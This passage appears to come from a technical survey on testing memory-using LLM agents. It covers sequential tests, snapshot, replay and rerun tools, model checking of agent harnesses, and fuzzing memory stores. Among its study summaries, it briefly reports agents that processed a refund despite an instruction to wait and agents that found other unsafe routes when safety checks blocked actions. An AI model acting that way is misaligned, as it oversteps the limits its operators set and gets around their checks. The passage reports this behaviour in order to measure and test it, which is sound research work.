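where $r$ is the acceptable pass rate, $\delta$ is the drop that the test should detect, and the normal distribution gives 1.960 and 1.282 for the two accepted risks. Bhardwaj gives 109. The factor of 2 belongs to a comparison between two samples, and the example tests one version against a fixed threshold. The standard one-sided formula for that case gives about 102, so 109 is a reasonable number of runs even though the printed formula doesn't produce it.

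For the sequential test, the report gives an average of 52 runs if the true pass rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. Its formulas give about 54 in both cases. The first figure is close, but the second makes the test look much quicker at catching a bad agent than it is. Compared with 102 fixed runs, the saving is a little under half either way. It also shrinks when the agent is neither clearly good nor clearly bad:

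| True pass rate | Average runs until a verdict |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | about 54 |
| 85% | about 80 |
| 80% | about 54 |

### What the reported savings rest on

Bhardwaj reports savings much larger than half. The experiments covered five language models and three kinds of task, with 7,605 runs in total. In a comparison using four of the models, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, a saving of 78%. This figure involves no old recordings, but every run in the comparison passed. Without failures, the total always reaches the limit after the same number of runs, so the test needed exactly 22 every time. This is the best case for a sequential test, and the saving would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails, as the table shows.

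A second technique compares "fingerprints" of the runs, which are lists of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool and how long its answer was. These carry more information than a pass or a failure, so a change in behaviour can show up in fewer runs. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes and that pass-or-fail testing detected none. But the pass rate stayed at 100%, so pass-or-fail testing had no drop to detect, and experiments with deliberately inserted faults had not yet been done. A changed fingerprint may be harmless. Fingerprints can also miss faults. An assistant that books the aisle seat instead of the window seat uses the same tools in the same order, so its fingerprint will hardly change unless it includes the seat.

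The headline saving of 100% arose because the full system made no new runs in the comparison and drew its verdicts entirely from old traces, meaning recordings of earlier runs. By Bhardwaj's own analysis, this can't work for a changed agent, because detecting a regression requires runs of the new version and the stored recordings may not include any. Old recordings can serve as the baseline, which saves the half of the runs that would have gone to the old version.

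The claimed 5- to 20-fold cost reduction depends partly on recordings. In a worked example, the cost of checking 50 scenarios falls from \$750 to \$11.10, but 35 of the scenarios use only recordings. If all 50 needed new runs, the cost would be \$37 at the same prices. That is still 20 times cheaper, but largely because 14 of the 18 runs per scenario use a cheaper language model in place of the real one. This assumes that the two models behave alike, which is a risky assumption for rare failures.

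For the travel assistant, recordings are useful when only the oracle has changed. A tester who adds the rule that no forgotten seat may appear in a booking can check it against last month's runs without running the assistant again. Recordings are less useful when the memory system has changed, because they contain the notes that the old version retrieved, and the new version may retrieve different ones from the first booking on.

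## Saving, restoring and replaying an agent's state

Even after a change to the memory system, recordings of earlier runs can show whether the rest of the harness still works. Engineers use the word "replay" for several ways of returning to a past run:

- Restoring a snapshot puts a saved copy of the agent's state back in place, so that the agent can continue from that moment.
- Recorded replay runs the harness code again. Whenever the code calls the language model or a tool, it gets the stored output of the original call.
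- A rerun from a snapshot restores the state and then continues with live model and tool calls.

By itself, restoring a saved state only lets a tester inspect what the agent held when the state was saved. To answer questions about the agent's behaviour, the tester needs one or both of the other two operations.

| Question | What the tester does | What runs live |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harness code still behave as before? | Replays the whole recording | The harness code |
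| Does a fix work on this incident? | Replays the recording but runs the changed part live | The harness code and the chosen steps |
| How often does the failure happen? | Restores the snapshot and reruns many times | Everything |

A recording can't answer the last question, because every replay gives the same result. A collection of recordings can't answer it either if people saved them because something had gone wrong. In *NovaFabric*, a report on an open-source recorder for agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) warns against treating a later rerun as a reproduction. Providers change their hosted models, so running the agent again is "a new experiment".

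It is easy to do one of these while intending another. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that the experiment's software was reusing cached model responses across repeats, so the planned reruns were actually replays. The problem was found before the main runs. If it had been missed, the agent would have looked perfectly consistent.

### What a complete snapshot holds

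A snapshot of the travel assistant must include all of its state: the messages, including any unfinished tool call; the memory records, with their deletion markers and usage counts; the search index; files and databases; and running processes and scheduled jobs. It must also record the clock time and the versions of the harness code, prompts, tool definitions, language model and embedding model.

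If a tester restores a June snapshot in December without setting the clock back, every note will be six months older, which can change a ranking that favours recent notes. For a hosted model, the tester may be able to record only the model's name, and the provider can later assign that name to a different version.

A missing index can go unnoticed. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that after a change of working directory, a link to one system's index pointed to an empty folder. Most searches then returned nothing, and the software raised no error. In a test of forgetting, a system with an empty index would appear to forget perfectly. The paper recommends checking before each run that a query with a known answer returns some text and that the number of stored items matches the log of what went in. The same checks work after a restore.

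All the parts also have to come from the same moment. If a tester restores the conversation from after a forget request but the memory store from before it, the assistant will have confirmed the deletion but will still find "aisle" in the store. This looks exactly like the deletion bug, even though the deletion code may be correct.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the checkpoints of existing agent systems have these two problems. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for differences that could change the task's outcome.

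| System | What its checkpoints cover | Runs that needed missing state | Runs with parts from different moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and workflow progress | 300 (86%) | 0 |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agent memory | 328 (95%) | 0 |
| Hermes | Project files; a rollback also removes the latest conversation turn | 254 (73%) | 240 (69%) |
| Cline | Project files and task history, which users can restore separately | 284 (82%) | 249 (72%) |
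| E2B | All files and processes in a sandbox | 0 | 0 |

Of the 1,735 runs, 67.2% needed state that the checkpoint had left out. Most of the tasks involved work on files and servers in a terminal, so checkpoints that leave out files were bound to do badly. A simple chat assistant might lose less. E2B did best because it saves the whole sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's tools run. But a sandbox snapshot doesn't include anything outside the sandbox, so if the travel assistant keeps its memories with a hosted service, restoring the sandbox leaves them unchanged.

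### Effects that remain after a restore

Restoring the assistant's saved state does not undo an email it has already sent. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that operate phones. Fully wiping a phone takes several minutes, so the test environment usually just returns to the home screen between tasks. No local reset can take back a post on social media.

Restoring a snapshot can even add to the damage. If the tester restores one taken just before the assistant booked a flight, the assistant has no record of the booking and may make it again. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent tends to word its request slightly differently the second time, so the outside service treats it as a new one. In their survey, only 27 of the 435 works provided any way to roll back.

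The safest solution is to replace the airline and the mail server with local stand-ins that are part of the snapshot. If the agent has to use a real service, the tester can sometimes follow each action with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. This may not restore the old state exactly, because the cancelled booking can stay in the customer's history, where the assistant may find a record of the aisle seat.

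### Planarian and TimeTravelContainer

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combine local snapshots with compensating actions. Their system, Planarian, runs local tools in a sandbox and sends requests to remote services through a proxy that logs them. It takes a snapshot between tool calls:

1. It waits for running calls to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the sandbox.
3. It saves the memory of the running processes, usually only the parts that have changed since the last snapshot. It also takes a snapshot of the file system, which copies no data until a file changes.
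4. It notes the current position in the log of remote requests.
5. It unfreezes the sandbox, and accepts the snapshot as valid only if every part succeeded.

To roll back to an earlier state, Planarian undoes the remote requests made since then in reverse order and restores the files and processes. To make database changes undoable, the proxy saves the old values before the agent changes a table and records afterwards which rows the change affected, all within one transaction. The proxy rejects requests it couldn't undo. The prototype does this for SQL databases, and each other kind of service would need its own rules.

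Planarian can also fork a snapshot, which starts a second, independent copy. This works for files and processes, but two copies writing to the same remote database would interfere with each other, so Planarian bars a forked copy from using any service that can undo changes but not create branches. To run twenty copies of the assistant at once, a tester needs either a separate bookings database for each copy or a database that can create branches.

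Planarian's measured time overhead is low. Taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software-configuration tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% and 59%, respectively. On 50 tasks with a remote database, snapshots and rollback together added 3%. These percentages depend partly on how long the language model takes to respond, because Planarian can save state during that time. A test that replaces the model with a mock has hardly any waiting time, so the relative overhead would be higher.

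Planarian is less suitable for testing memory because a rollback restores the environment but deliberately leaves the agent's conversation alone, so that the agent can learn from the failed attempt. A memory test needs the conversation restored too. If "aisle" from the abandoned attempt is still in the conversation, the assistant can book an aisle seat without consulting its memory. The tester would have to restore the messages separately and make sure that the memory store is either inside the sandbox or behind the proxy.

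*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that forks a running container, which is a sandbox with its own processes, files and network, instead of saving and reloading it. At first the original and the copy share all their memory. When either one first writes to a block of memory, the system makes a private copy of that block, a technique called copy-on-write. The resources a fork uses therefore depend mostly on what changes afterwards.

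The main tests used a chip-design program with two designs loaded:

| | Save and reload | Live fork |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy a session, smaller design | 86.5 s | 1.03 s |
| Time to copy a session, larger design | 185.7 s | 3.01 s |
| Memory for six working copies, smaller design | 27.9 GB | 12.2 GB |
| Memory for six working copies, larger design | 62.4 GB | 40.9 GB |

These experiments replayed fixed sequences of tool operations without a language model, so they measured the copying but not agents' answers. The travel assistant has far less in memory than a chip-design program, so it would save less time per copy. Its larger gain would come from not having to rebuild its history. A tester could run 200 sessions with live model calls once, then fork the resulting state for every test that needs a customer with a long history.

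Forking can also make reruns too similar. A fork copies the state of any random number generator inside the container, so if the language model runs there too, all the copies may sample the same tokens. The tester should give each copy a new seed after the fork.

### A separate copy for each test

In the seat example, asking a question leaves the correct state unchanged. In a real memory system, asking can change what the agent will remember later. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rule that the system MemoryBank uses, which imitates human forgetting. Each memory has a strength $S$, which starts at 1, and a time $t$ since its last use. The usual formula for retention is

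$$R = e^{-t/S}.$$

Every recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to zero. With $t$ in days, retention after three days is $e^{-3} = 0.05$ if nobody asks about the seat. If a tester asks on the second day to check that the memory is there, retention on the third day is $e^{-1/2} = 0.61$, about twelve times as high as without the check.

In *MEMOIR*, retrieving a useful item makes it easier to retrieve again, and rarely retrieved items get a bonus that depends on the total number of queries so far. A question about hotels can therefore change the scores of notes about seats. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* describes an agent system that marks a memory as recent whenever something reads it, and argues that designers should treat every retrieval as a possible change of state. Many agents also store the exchange itself as a new memory.

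So a tester who asks about the seat after every step is testing a different history from one who asks only at the end. If forking takes few resources, the tester can avoid this by copying the agent at each checkpoint, asking the copy about the seat and then discarding it.

Tests can also affect each other through the environment. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an early session gave the agent a fact it would need later and an instruction not to act on it yet. Some agents processed a refund immediately anyway. The later session, meant to test whether the agent remembered the fact, then passed because the refund was already in the database. The experimenters changed the scoring so that a session counted as a success only if the required change happened during that session. In 9,940 sessions, this rule caught 22 tests whose goal had already been met at the start.

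*SkillBuffBench* (2026) has a stricter procedure for runs that should be independent. Each run gets a new working directory, a new session and a new memory namespace, which is a separate area of the memory store. Runs may share login credentials but not history or cache folders, and nothing one run produces enters a later run's input. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives each test sequence a fresh copy of the code and a memory namespace for the condition under test.

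Tests should reset the agent's state between histories but preserve it within each one. *No Reset* (2026) removed the resets between tasks in two existing benchmarks, leaving the tasks and grading unchanged. Some models became less accurate, and all of them distributed their effort differently. The agents reused scripts from earlier tasks, but they also carried over unchecked assumptions. A test suite that resets the travel assistant after every message would miss such failures, as well as the seat bug.

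### Chronicle and replay with some steps live

A run can be replayed in full only if its recording is complete. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. Whenever an agent's decision had varied between runs of the same case, the logging software had rewritten the logs and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so the most interesting cases could not be replayed in full.

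The surviving records show why a recording should contain more than the final answer. One agent made the same decision in every run on 84% of its cases, but used the same sequence of tools in every run on only 26%. In one case, it chose to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns recordings into regression tests, which check that a failure doesn't return after a fix. A developer marks the boundaries in an agent's code, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle stores an envelope with the input, the output, and details such as the model version. It labels envelopes by name and count, so the envelope for the second call to the model is labeled agent[2].

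In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the replay tests the code between the boundaries. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some crossings to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

In one incident from Chronicle's benchmark, a customer asks to sell about \$1,000 worth of a stock. The agent passes 1,000 to the trading tool, which treats it as a number of shares and sells about \$190,000 worth. The fix adds a limit to the trading tool. To test it, Chronicle returns the recorded output for agent[1], which contains the faulty order, and runs place_order[1] and agent[2] live. The test fails with the old tool, which sells the shares, and passes with the new one, which blocks the order. If place_order[1] also returned its recorded output, the test would show the sale of 1,000 shares whether or not the limit existed.

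Chronicle matches calls to recordings by position, so the third call at a boundary receives the third recorded envelope for that boundary. Its one safeguard against recordings that no longer fit the code is to stop the replay with an error if the new code makes more or fewer calls than the recording contains. This check misses changes that keep the counts the same, such as two tools running in the opposite order. Chawla and Koul suggest that a checksum over the order of the calls would catch reordering, but the version they evaluated doesn't have one. Calls that the developer forgot to mark run live without any check.

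For all six incidents in the benchmark, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty tool, passed on the repaired one, and still passed after harmless edits. The same people wrote the incidents, the fixes and the tests, so these results mainly show that the mechanism works.

Chawla and Koul's mutation study is more informative. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing one comparison operator with another, and counted how many the tests detected. The cut-point tests detected 51. Tests that stubbed every boundary, so that every call returned its recorded output, inevitably detected none because the changed tools never ran.

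The cut-point tests missed 141 changes, but 110 of these made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input. The other 31 altered only details that the tests deliberately ignored. The tests caught 62% of the 82 changes that did affect behaviour on that input. No missed change let the recorded harmful action through, but a different order might still get past a broken limit. A recording tests only one input, so it can't replace generated histories.

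Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, and replaying all six incidents took a few milliseconds. A deterministic function simulated every model call in the benchmark, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Full replay gave identical results all 20 times, but the model calls were deterministic, so the agents would have behaved identically without it. The incidents also had only three steps each, with no loops, retries or persistent memory.

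### SymTrace and the difference between repair and luck

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested replay with a real language model in *Repair or Resample?*. They studied systems in which several agents work together on web tasks, and asked whether methods meant to repair failed runs actually fix anything. When a method restarts the task and succeeds, it may have corrected the mistake, or the model may simply have made different choices.

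Their tool, SymTrace, saves a bundle for each run:

$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle$$

$T$ is the task, $s_0$ the initial state and $c$ the configuration. $G$ is a graph that shows which events depended on which, $O$ is the order in which they happened, and $R$ contains every model and tool call with its result. SymTrace uses this record to rebuild the moment before the failure, rather than saving a snapshot of it. It restarts the system from $s_0$ and returns recorded results until it reaches a chosen step. From that step on, all calls are live.

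Before it returns a result, SymTrace compares the new request's position and full content with those of the recorded request. If either differs, the replay stops. This check is stricter than Chronicle's, which only counts calls.

Luan and colleagues ran 200 tasks on three agent systems and kept the 536 runs that failed. They then tried to reproduce each failure three times, both by rerunning the whole task and by replaying the run up to the step where annotators had located the failure.

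| | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in a single attempt | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Every replayed step matched the original exactly, so most of the remaining variation arose after the switch to live calls. In one run, Wikipedia had answered a request the first time but refused it during the replay because of too many requests. The language model that judged whether two failures were the same also made occasional errors. In 71% of cases, SymTrace could replay only two or three steps before the failure, which left little for it to hold fixed. Its advantage in single attempts was 9.8 percentage points in those cases, and 25.7 points where it could replay at least nine steps. This difference matters for agents with memory, whose failures may come at the end of long histories.

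Rerunning a failed task up to three times produced an accepted answer in 6.9% of cases. Methods that first asked a model to reflect on the mistake or criticise the answer did slightly worse, at 4.3% and 3.7%. Some of the accepted answers didn't fix the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, and the pages the agents found didn't contain the data. In a plain rerun, an agent guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the benchmark accepted it.

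Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful tasks three times each. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, although the temperature was zero throughout. So if a failed task succeeds after a developer changes the code, the change may not be the reason.

Replaying a run up to a suspicious step and adding specific advice there worked best, repairing 20.15% of the failures in one attempt. Replaying up to a random step, without specific advice, repaired only 3.7%, so replay alone doesn't explain the gain. The experiment didn't include runs that resumed at the suspicious step with no advice, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of step and how much from the advice.

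### When a recorded reply no longer fits

Luan and colleagues give four conditions under which a replay faithfully rebuilds the past:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the configuration are the same.
2. The code between model and tool calls is deterministic.
3. The recording includes everything from outside that affected the state.
4. The replay checks each request before it returns the recorded result.

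A test of new code breaks the first condition on purpose, so the tester needs a condition that applies to single calls. Let $x_i$ be the complete input to call $i$ in the recording. Let $e_i$ be whatever else determines the result, such as the contents of a database, the time or the model version. If the same call has the input $x'_i$ and surroundings $e'_i$ in the new run, its recorded output stays valid when

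$$x'_i = x_i \quad \text{and} \quad e'_i = e_i.$$

For a model call, $x_i$ includes the retrieved memories. Some differences in form don't matter. Khatchadourian's example is the order of named fields in a tool's input. But the tester has to choose carefully what to ignore, because a changed account number usually matters.

If part of the run is live, the tester must also recreate any recorded changes that the live steps depend on, because returning a recorded result doesn't repeat the action that produced it. For example, if the replay returns "booking confirmed" without making a booking, a live step that later looks for the booking will find nothing. The tester can either restore the booking from a snapshot or carry out the write again in a test database.

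A change to the memory code can quickly make a recording invalid. For example, a developer might have a recording of the original seat bug, with each message in a new session, and then change the delete function to remove all seat records instead of only the newest. During the replay, the memory system runs live with the new code, while the model's replies come from the recording.

| Model call | Input in the recording | Input with the new code | Recorded reply |
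|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to "aisle" | No seat notes | The same | Valid |
| Respond to "window" | "Aisle" note | The same | Valid |
| Respond to the forget request | Both notes | The same | Valid: calls the delete function |
| Confirm the deletion | "1 record deleted" | "2 records deleted" | No longer valid |
| Respond to the booking request | "Aisle" note | No seat notes | No longer valid: books an aisle seat |

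The last recorded reply answers an input that no longer exists. The number of model calls hasn't changed, so a check that only counts calls would accept the reply. The assistant would book an aisle seat, and the test would fail although the fix is correct. A test that wrongly passes is worse. Suppose the recording comes from a correct run, in which the assistant asked which seat the customer wanted, and a later change to the memory code brings back the old preference. Replaying the recorded question would hide the new bug, and the test would pass.

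With strict matching, the replay stops at the confirmation because "1 record deleted" has become "2 records deleted". NovaFabric also ends a replay at any divergence. Stopping prevents a wrong verdict but doesn't show whether the fix works. The tester has two options for finding that out.

One option is to leave out the model and check the input it would receive. After the forget request, the text that the harness prepares for the booking call should contain no seat preference. If the retrieval code is deterministic, a single replay is enough to check this history.

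The other is to find out what the assistant does with the new input. The tester replays the recording up to the confirmation, takes a snapshot there, and runs the rest live in many separate copies. As before, 59 runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure probability just below 5%, but only for histories that begin exactly as this one did. If the model sometimes stores "window" in a different form, the recorded beginning never includes that case, so the tester has to rerun the whole history from an empty memory to cover it.

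A new embedding model invalidates a recording at the first search that returns different notes. If the memory system uses a language model to extract facts, a new extraction prompt invalidates the recording at the first write. A new language model invalidates every recorded model reply but not necessarily the tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the tool results recorded in past investigations and comparing its conclusions with the old ones. This works as long as the new model makes the same tool calls. If it searches memory for "Lisbon flight" where the old model searched for "seat preference", the recording contains no result for that search, and the tester needs a rule for what happens next, such as stopping or running the search live on a restored copy of the store.

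## Searching the space of possible histories

A recording covers one history, and a random generator covers only the histories it happens to draw, so both can miss a fault that occurs only after one particular order of events. Model checking avoids this by checking every state that a system can reach. This works well for the harness, but the memory system and the whole agent have far too many states, so testers have to settle for a search that tries the more promising histories first.

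### Visiting every state once

Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe TLC, a model checker for designs written in the mathematical language TLA+. The engineer specifies the initial states, the rules for moving from one state to the next, and an invariant. TLC keeps a set of all the states it has seen and a queue of those whose next states it still has to compute. It repeats four steps:

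1. Take the first state from the queue and compute every possible next state.
2. Discard the next states that are already in the seen set.
3. Check the invariant in each new state. If it fails, stop and report the path from the initial state.
4. Add each new state to the end of the queue and to the seen set, with a pointer to the state before it.

The queue orders states by their distance from the start, so the reported path is as short as possible. If the queue empties, the invariant holds in every reachable state. To save space, the seen set stores only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, which leaves a tiny chance of confusing two states.

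For the faulty seat store, a state is the list of records together with the preference the assistant should hold. The invariant is that the newest record matches this preference, and the store is empty when there is no preference. Each row of the table shows one state from the queue and the states that the three operations produce from it.

| Records | Tell "aisle" | Tell "window" | Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
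| None | aisle | window | Not allowed |
| aisle | aisle, aisle | aisle, window | None (already seen) |
| window | window, aisle | window, window | None (already seen) |
| aisle, aisle | aisle, aisle, aisle | aisle, aisle, window | aisle (invariant fails) |

After reaching ten different states, the search reports the path "aisle", "aisle", forget. A correct store that keeps one value and deletes it on request has only three states. When the search runs on that store, its queue is empty after eight transitions, which shows that the invariant holds for histories of any length. Random tests could not show this, no matter how many passed.

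A store designed to keep old records has infinitely many possible states because its list can always grow. The engineer therefore adds a constraint, such as at most three records, and TLC does not expand states beyond it. The result does not cover longer lists, but even a search with small limits can be useful. A specification of a processor's memory had so many possible next states that TLC could exhaust only a model with two processors making at most one request each, yet that search still found an error.

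### Skipping orders that make no difference

TLC checks a design that an engineer wrote down. *Between Testing and Verification* distinguishes two ways to model-check an actual program. One extracts an abstract model from the code, and the other systematically runs the program itself through its possible behaviours.

Godefroid's *Model Checking for Programming Languages using VeriSoft* describes a tool that does not keep a set of the states it has already seen, because saving the complete state of a running program is difficult. To try another branch, the tool restarts the program and makes a different choice at some point. This method, called stateless search, needs little storage but repeats a lot of work. In a standard toy example with four processes that compete for shared resources, a stateless search executes 386,816 transitions, only 708 of them distinct, so it executes each one 546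 times on average.

Much of this repetition comes from operations whose order doesn't matter. Two operations are independent if neither can make the other impossible and both orders lead to the same state. Ana and Ben stating their seat preferences is an example, as long as their memories are separate. If ten customers each state one preference, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. With a seen set, the search visits only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, one for each group of customers who have already spoken. Partial-order reduction tries a single order, which passes through eleven states. The skipped orders pass through other intermediate states, so the method needs extra conditions if the invariant could fail in one of them.

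*Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software* presents a method that finds out which operations are independent by running the program in an arbitrary order and tracking which steps interact, for instance because one writes a variable that another reads. The method then goes back and tries other orders only at those points. Two orders are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent steps turns one into the other. According to *Data-centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2016), the method covers at least one order from each group of equivalent ones, as long as the state space is finite and has no cycles.

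### Enumerating the model's decisions

The harness often needs to know only which of a few options the language model chose. A stub can therefore return each option in turn without calling a model. Suppose the travel assistant's harness offers four options at every step: search memory, delete a record, book or reply. Over ten steps there are

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

paths, and over twenty steps about a trillion.

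Merging paths that reach the same control state makes the search much smaller. The control state is the position in the harness code plus any flags the code reads to decide what to do. With 12 positions, no flags and at most four transitions from each state, the search has at most $12 \times 4 = 48$ transitions to try, however long the paths are. Five yes-or-no flags raise the limit to 384 states and 1,536 transitions.

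Stately's *Testing and verification* documents a tool of this kind, currently in alpha, for developers who write the harness as a state machine. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of 5,000. The tool tries every decision the harness would accept, finds that the request can end in a refund or a denial, and confirms that the harness blocks automatic approval for amounts over 100. It can also make model or tool calls fail, so that the search reaches the error-handling code.

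Developers can supply a function that gives each state a key, and the search merges states with the same key. Stately warns that the key has to include every field that later decisions read. Suppose the harness deletes a record only after the customer confirms, but the key leaves out the confirmation. The search then treats the confirmed and unconfirmed states as the same. If it reaches the unconfirmed one first, it may never try the deletion.

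When the tool reports that a state is unreachable, that result is a proof only if the search was complete. By default, the tool stops at 8 decisions per path and 200 finished paths, so it would cut off the ten-step example unless the developer raised the limits. For a chat loop that never ends, the tool can prove a state unreachable only on paths up to a certain length. The tool can fill in fields that have a few possible values, and for amounts the developer can list values on both sides of each threshold. But a memory search query is free text, so the tool marks the search as incomplete unless the developer supplies queries to try.

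The search treats timers as events that may arrive whenever the harness is waiting. For the travel assistant, it would try running the nightly job both before and after a forget request. The old preference could come back if the job runs after the request. But the search ignores the length of delays, so it may report a path where a one-day timer goes off before a one-minute timer.

Some rules concern the order of events, such as "no booking between a forget request and the deletion". A model checker turns this rule into a small state machine with the states "nothing pending", "deletion pending" and "violated", and then searches pairs of a harness state and a rule state. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of search to workflow graphs that its tool extracts from four agent frameworks. The largest search tested had only 24 pairs. In one workflow, the agent could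 draft an email without the human review that should follow, a path that ten random runs had missed. Structural checks, such as looking for steps with no way out, took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes. The team wrote the 18 test workflows and put defects in some of them, so the results don't show how common such defects are in real products.

### States that never repeat

Exhaustive search can also include the decisions of a real language model if the state is simple enough. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that turns each state into a prompt, gets the model's choice and builds the set of states those choices can reach. In one example, a taxi's state consists of its position, fuel level and passenger status. The model decides from the current state alone, so when all three values recur, the search has nothing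 new to explore from there. An agent with persistent memory could return to the same three values with different notes and decide differently.

Free-text notes rarely repeat exactly, so the seen set discards almost nothing. With four possible operations at each of ten steps, the search would carry out about 1.4 million operations. At two seconds per language model call, that would take 32 days.

Even then, the search would have tried only one result of each operation. TLC must compute every possible next state, but running a language-model write once produces only one of them. If a state recurs, the search still can't discard it safely, because repeating an operation from that state may produce a different result. Stateless search may not even get back to an earlier state, because it restarts the agent and repeats the same operations, which may turn out differently. A tester can return to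 that state by restoring a snapshot, but this requires storing and copying the snapshot.

Grouping states under abstract labels lets the search match new states against the seen set, but a label that leaves out too much can hide the bug. Suppose the label for the seat store contains only the correct preference and the newest record. The label is then the same whether the customer has said "aisle" once or twice, so the search discards the state with two records as already seen and never tries a forget request there. It finds three labels, runs out of states after eight transitions and reports that the faulty store is correct.

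### Writes that compete in retrieval

Partial-order reduction relies on operations that touch different data. In an ordinary database, recording that a customer has a sister in Lisbon doesn't affect the field that holds the seat preference. But a similarity search compares the query with all of the customer's notes, so any new note can affect the result of any later search. In the earlier example, where the assistant retrieved only two notes, a booking made before the remark about the sister got a window seat, and one made after it got an aisle seat. If partial-order reduction treated the remark and the booking as independent, it would try only one order and could miss the fault.

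Two writes can also depend on each other. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an update in a well-designed memory system does more than append a record. Its result can therefore depend on what else the system is processing. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested Mem0 and a similar system, MemU, on sessions made by joining two, four or eight original sessions. As the combined sessions grew longer, more facts were missing from memory and answers became less accurate.

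*RoutePrism* includes a small exhaustive search over orders. Each user had four to seven records, so there were at most 5,040 orders to try. The memory in this test grouped similar records and kept only the last one to arrive in each group. About 80% of the orders changed which records survived. The researchers then compared the original order with its reverse and examined 33 questions for which a record that supported the answer survived in one of the two orders but not in the other:

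| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Supporting record present | 87.5% |
| Supporting record missing | 21.0% |
| Supporting record put back | 88.1% |
| Another record added instead | 28.0% |

The researchers designed this memory to isolate the fault, so the 80% doesn't apply to commercial products. Order had other effects in two published designs, MemoChat and A-MEM. Reversing the order in MemoChat, which summarises conversations, changed the text the model received for all 63 questions, although the underlying sources changed for only one. In A-MEM, it changed stored tags and descriptions but never the text the model received. The two resulting A-MEM stores are interchangeable for these questions, but a later write that reads the tags could make them diverge.

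Some orders are still safe to skip. If Ana and Ben each perform five operations, there are 252 ways to interleave them, but testing one is enough if their memories are separate. A tester checking whether one customer's preference can leak to another can't assume that the memories are separate.

### What a proof about an abstract model covers

Suppose a complete search of the harness finds no path on which a booking follows a forget request without a deletion in between. This result holds whichever options the language model chooses, so it still holds when the developers switch to another language model. It doesn't show that the language model recognises a forget request or deletes the right record, because the abstract model used in the search contains no notes or messages.

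*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents, and concludes that no system yet provides formal safety guarantees for whole tasks. In one of the studies, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes.

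The abstract model can also differ from the code. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that generates TLA+ models of software and checks that they match the code. The system found 62 bugs. Two AI agents that wrote such models without this check found 2 and 3 bugs, and reported violations that could not happen in the real code. One agent wrote an invariant that assumed the software had verified a certificate, although the protocol did not guarantee that.

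Testers can check a reported violation by trying it on the real system. *AgentRFC* (2026) does this for the protocols that agents use to communicate. TLC finds a path that breaks a rule, and a second program replays it against a live implementation. If the model omits a faulty step, the search can't produce a path that includes it, so replay won't reveal the fault. Even on an accurate graph, a path may depend on a choice that the language model would never make. Xavier and colleagues treat every branch as possible and haven't measured how many false alarms result.

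### Guided search with U-Fuzz

A fuzzer searches for new behaviour without trying to cover every possible history. It changes known inputs, runs the program on them, keeps the ones that produce new behaviour and changes those again. In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues used information about a chess program's state to guide the search, and their fuzzer reached more than 100 times as many different board positions as existing tools. Stores full of notes are harder to compare than board positions, so a fuzzer for memory needs another way to recognise new behaviour.

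U-Fuzz, the tool in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, mainly uses the notes that retrieval returns. It starts from checkpoints, which are copies of the memory an agent has built up during a long conversation. A checkpoint and a question together form a seed. If the memory system can't copy its state, U-Fuzz replays the conversation in a new session. Copying is safer when a language model writes the memory, because a replay may produce different notes.

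U-Fuzz makes one change at a time to either the question or the memory. For a seed that asks which seat Ana prefers, the six types of change might look like this:

| Change | Example | U-Fuzz reports a failure if |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "What is Ana's preferred seat?" | The answer or its supporting note is lost |
| Ask about another stored fact | "Which seat does Ben prefer?" | The agent doesn't switch to Ben's preference |
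| Ask about something not stored | "What is Ana's locker code?" | The agent gives a factual answer |
| Update the memory | Ana now prefers the window | The new note is missing or ranks below the old one |
| Delete from the memory | Remove Ana's seat preference | The agent still retrieves or uses it |
| Change something unrelated | Ben likes skiing | Ana's answer or its supporting note changes |

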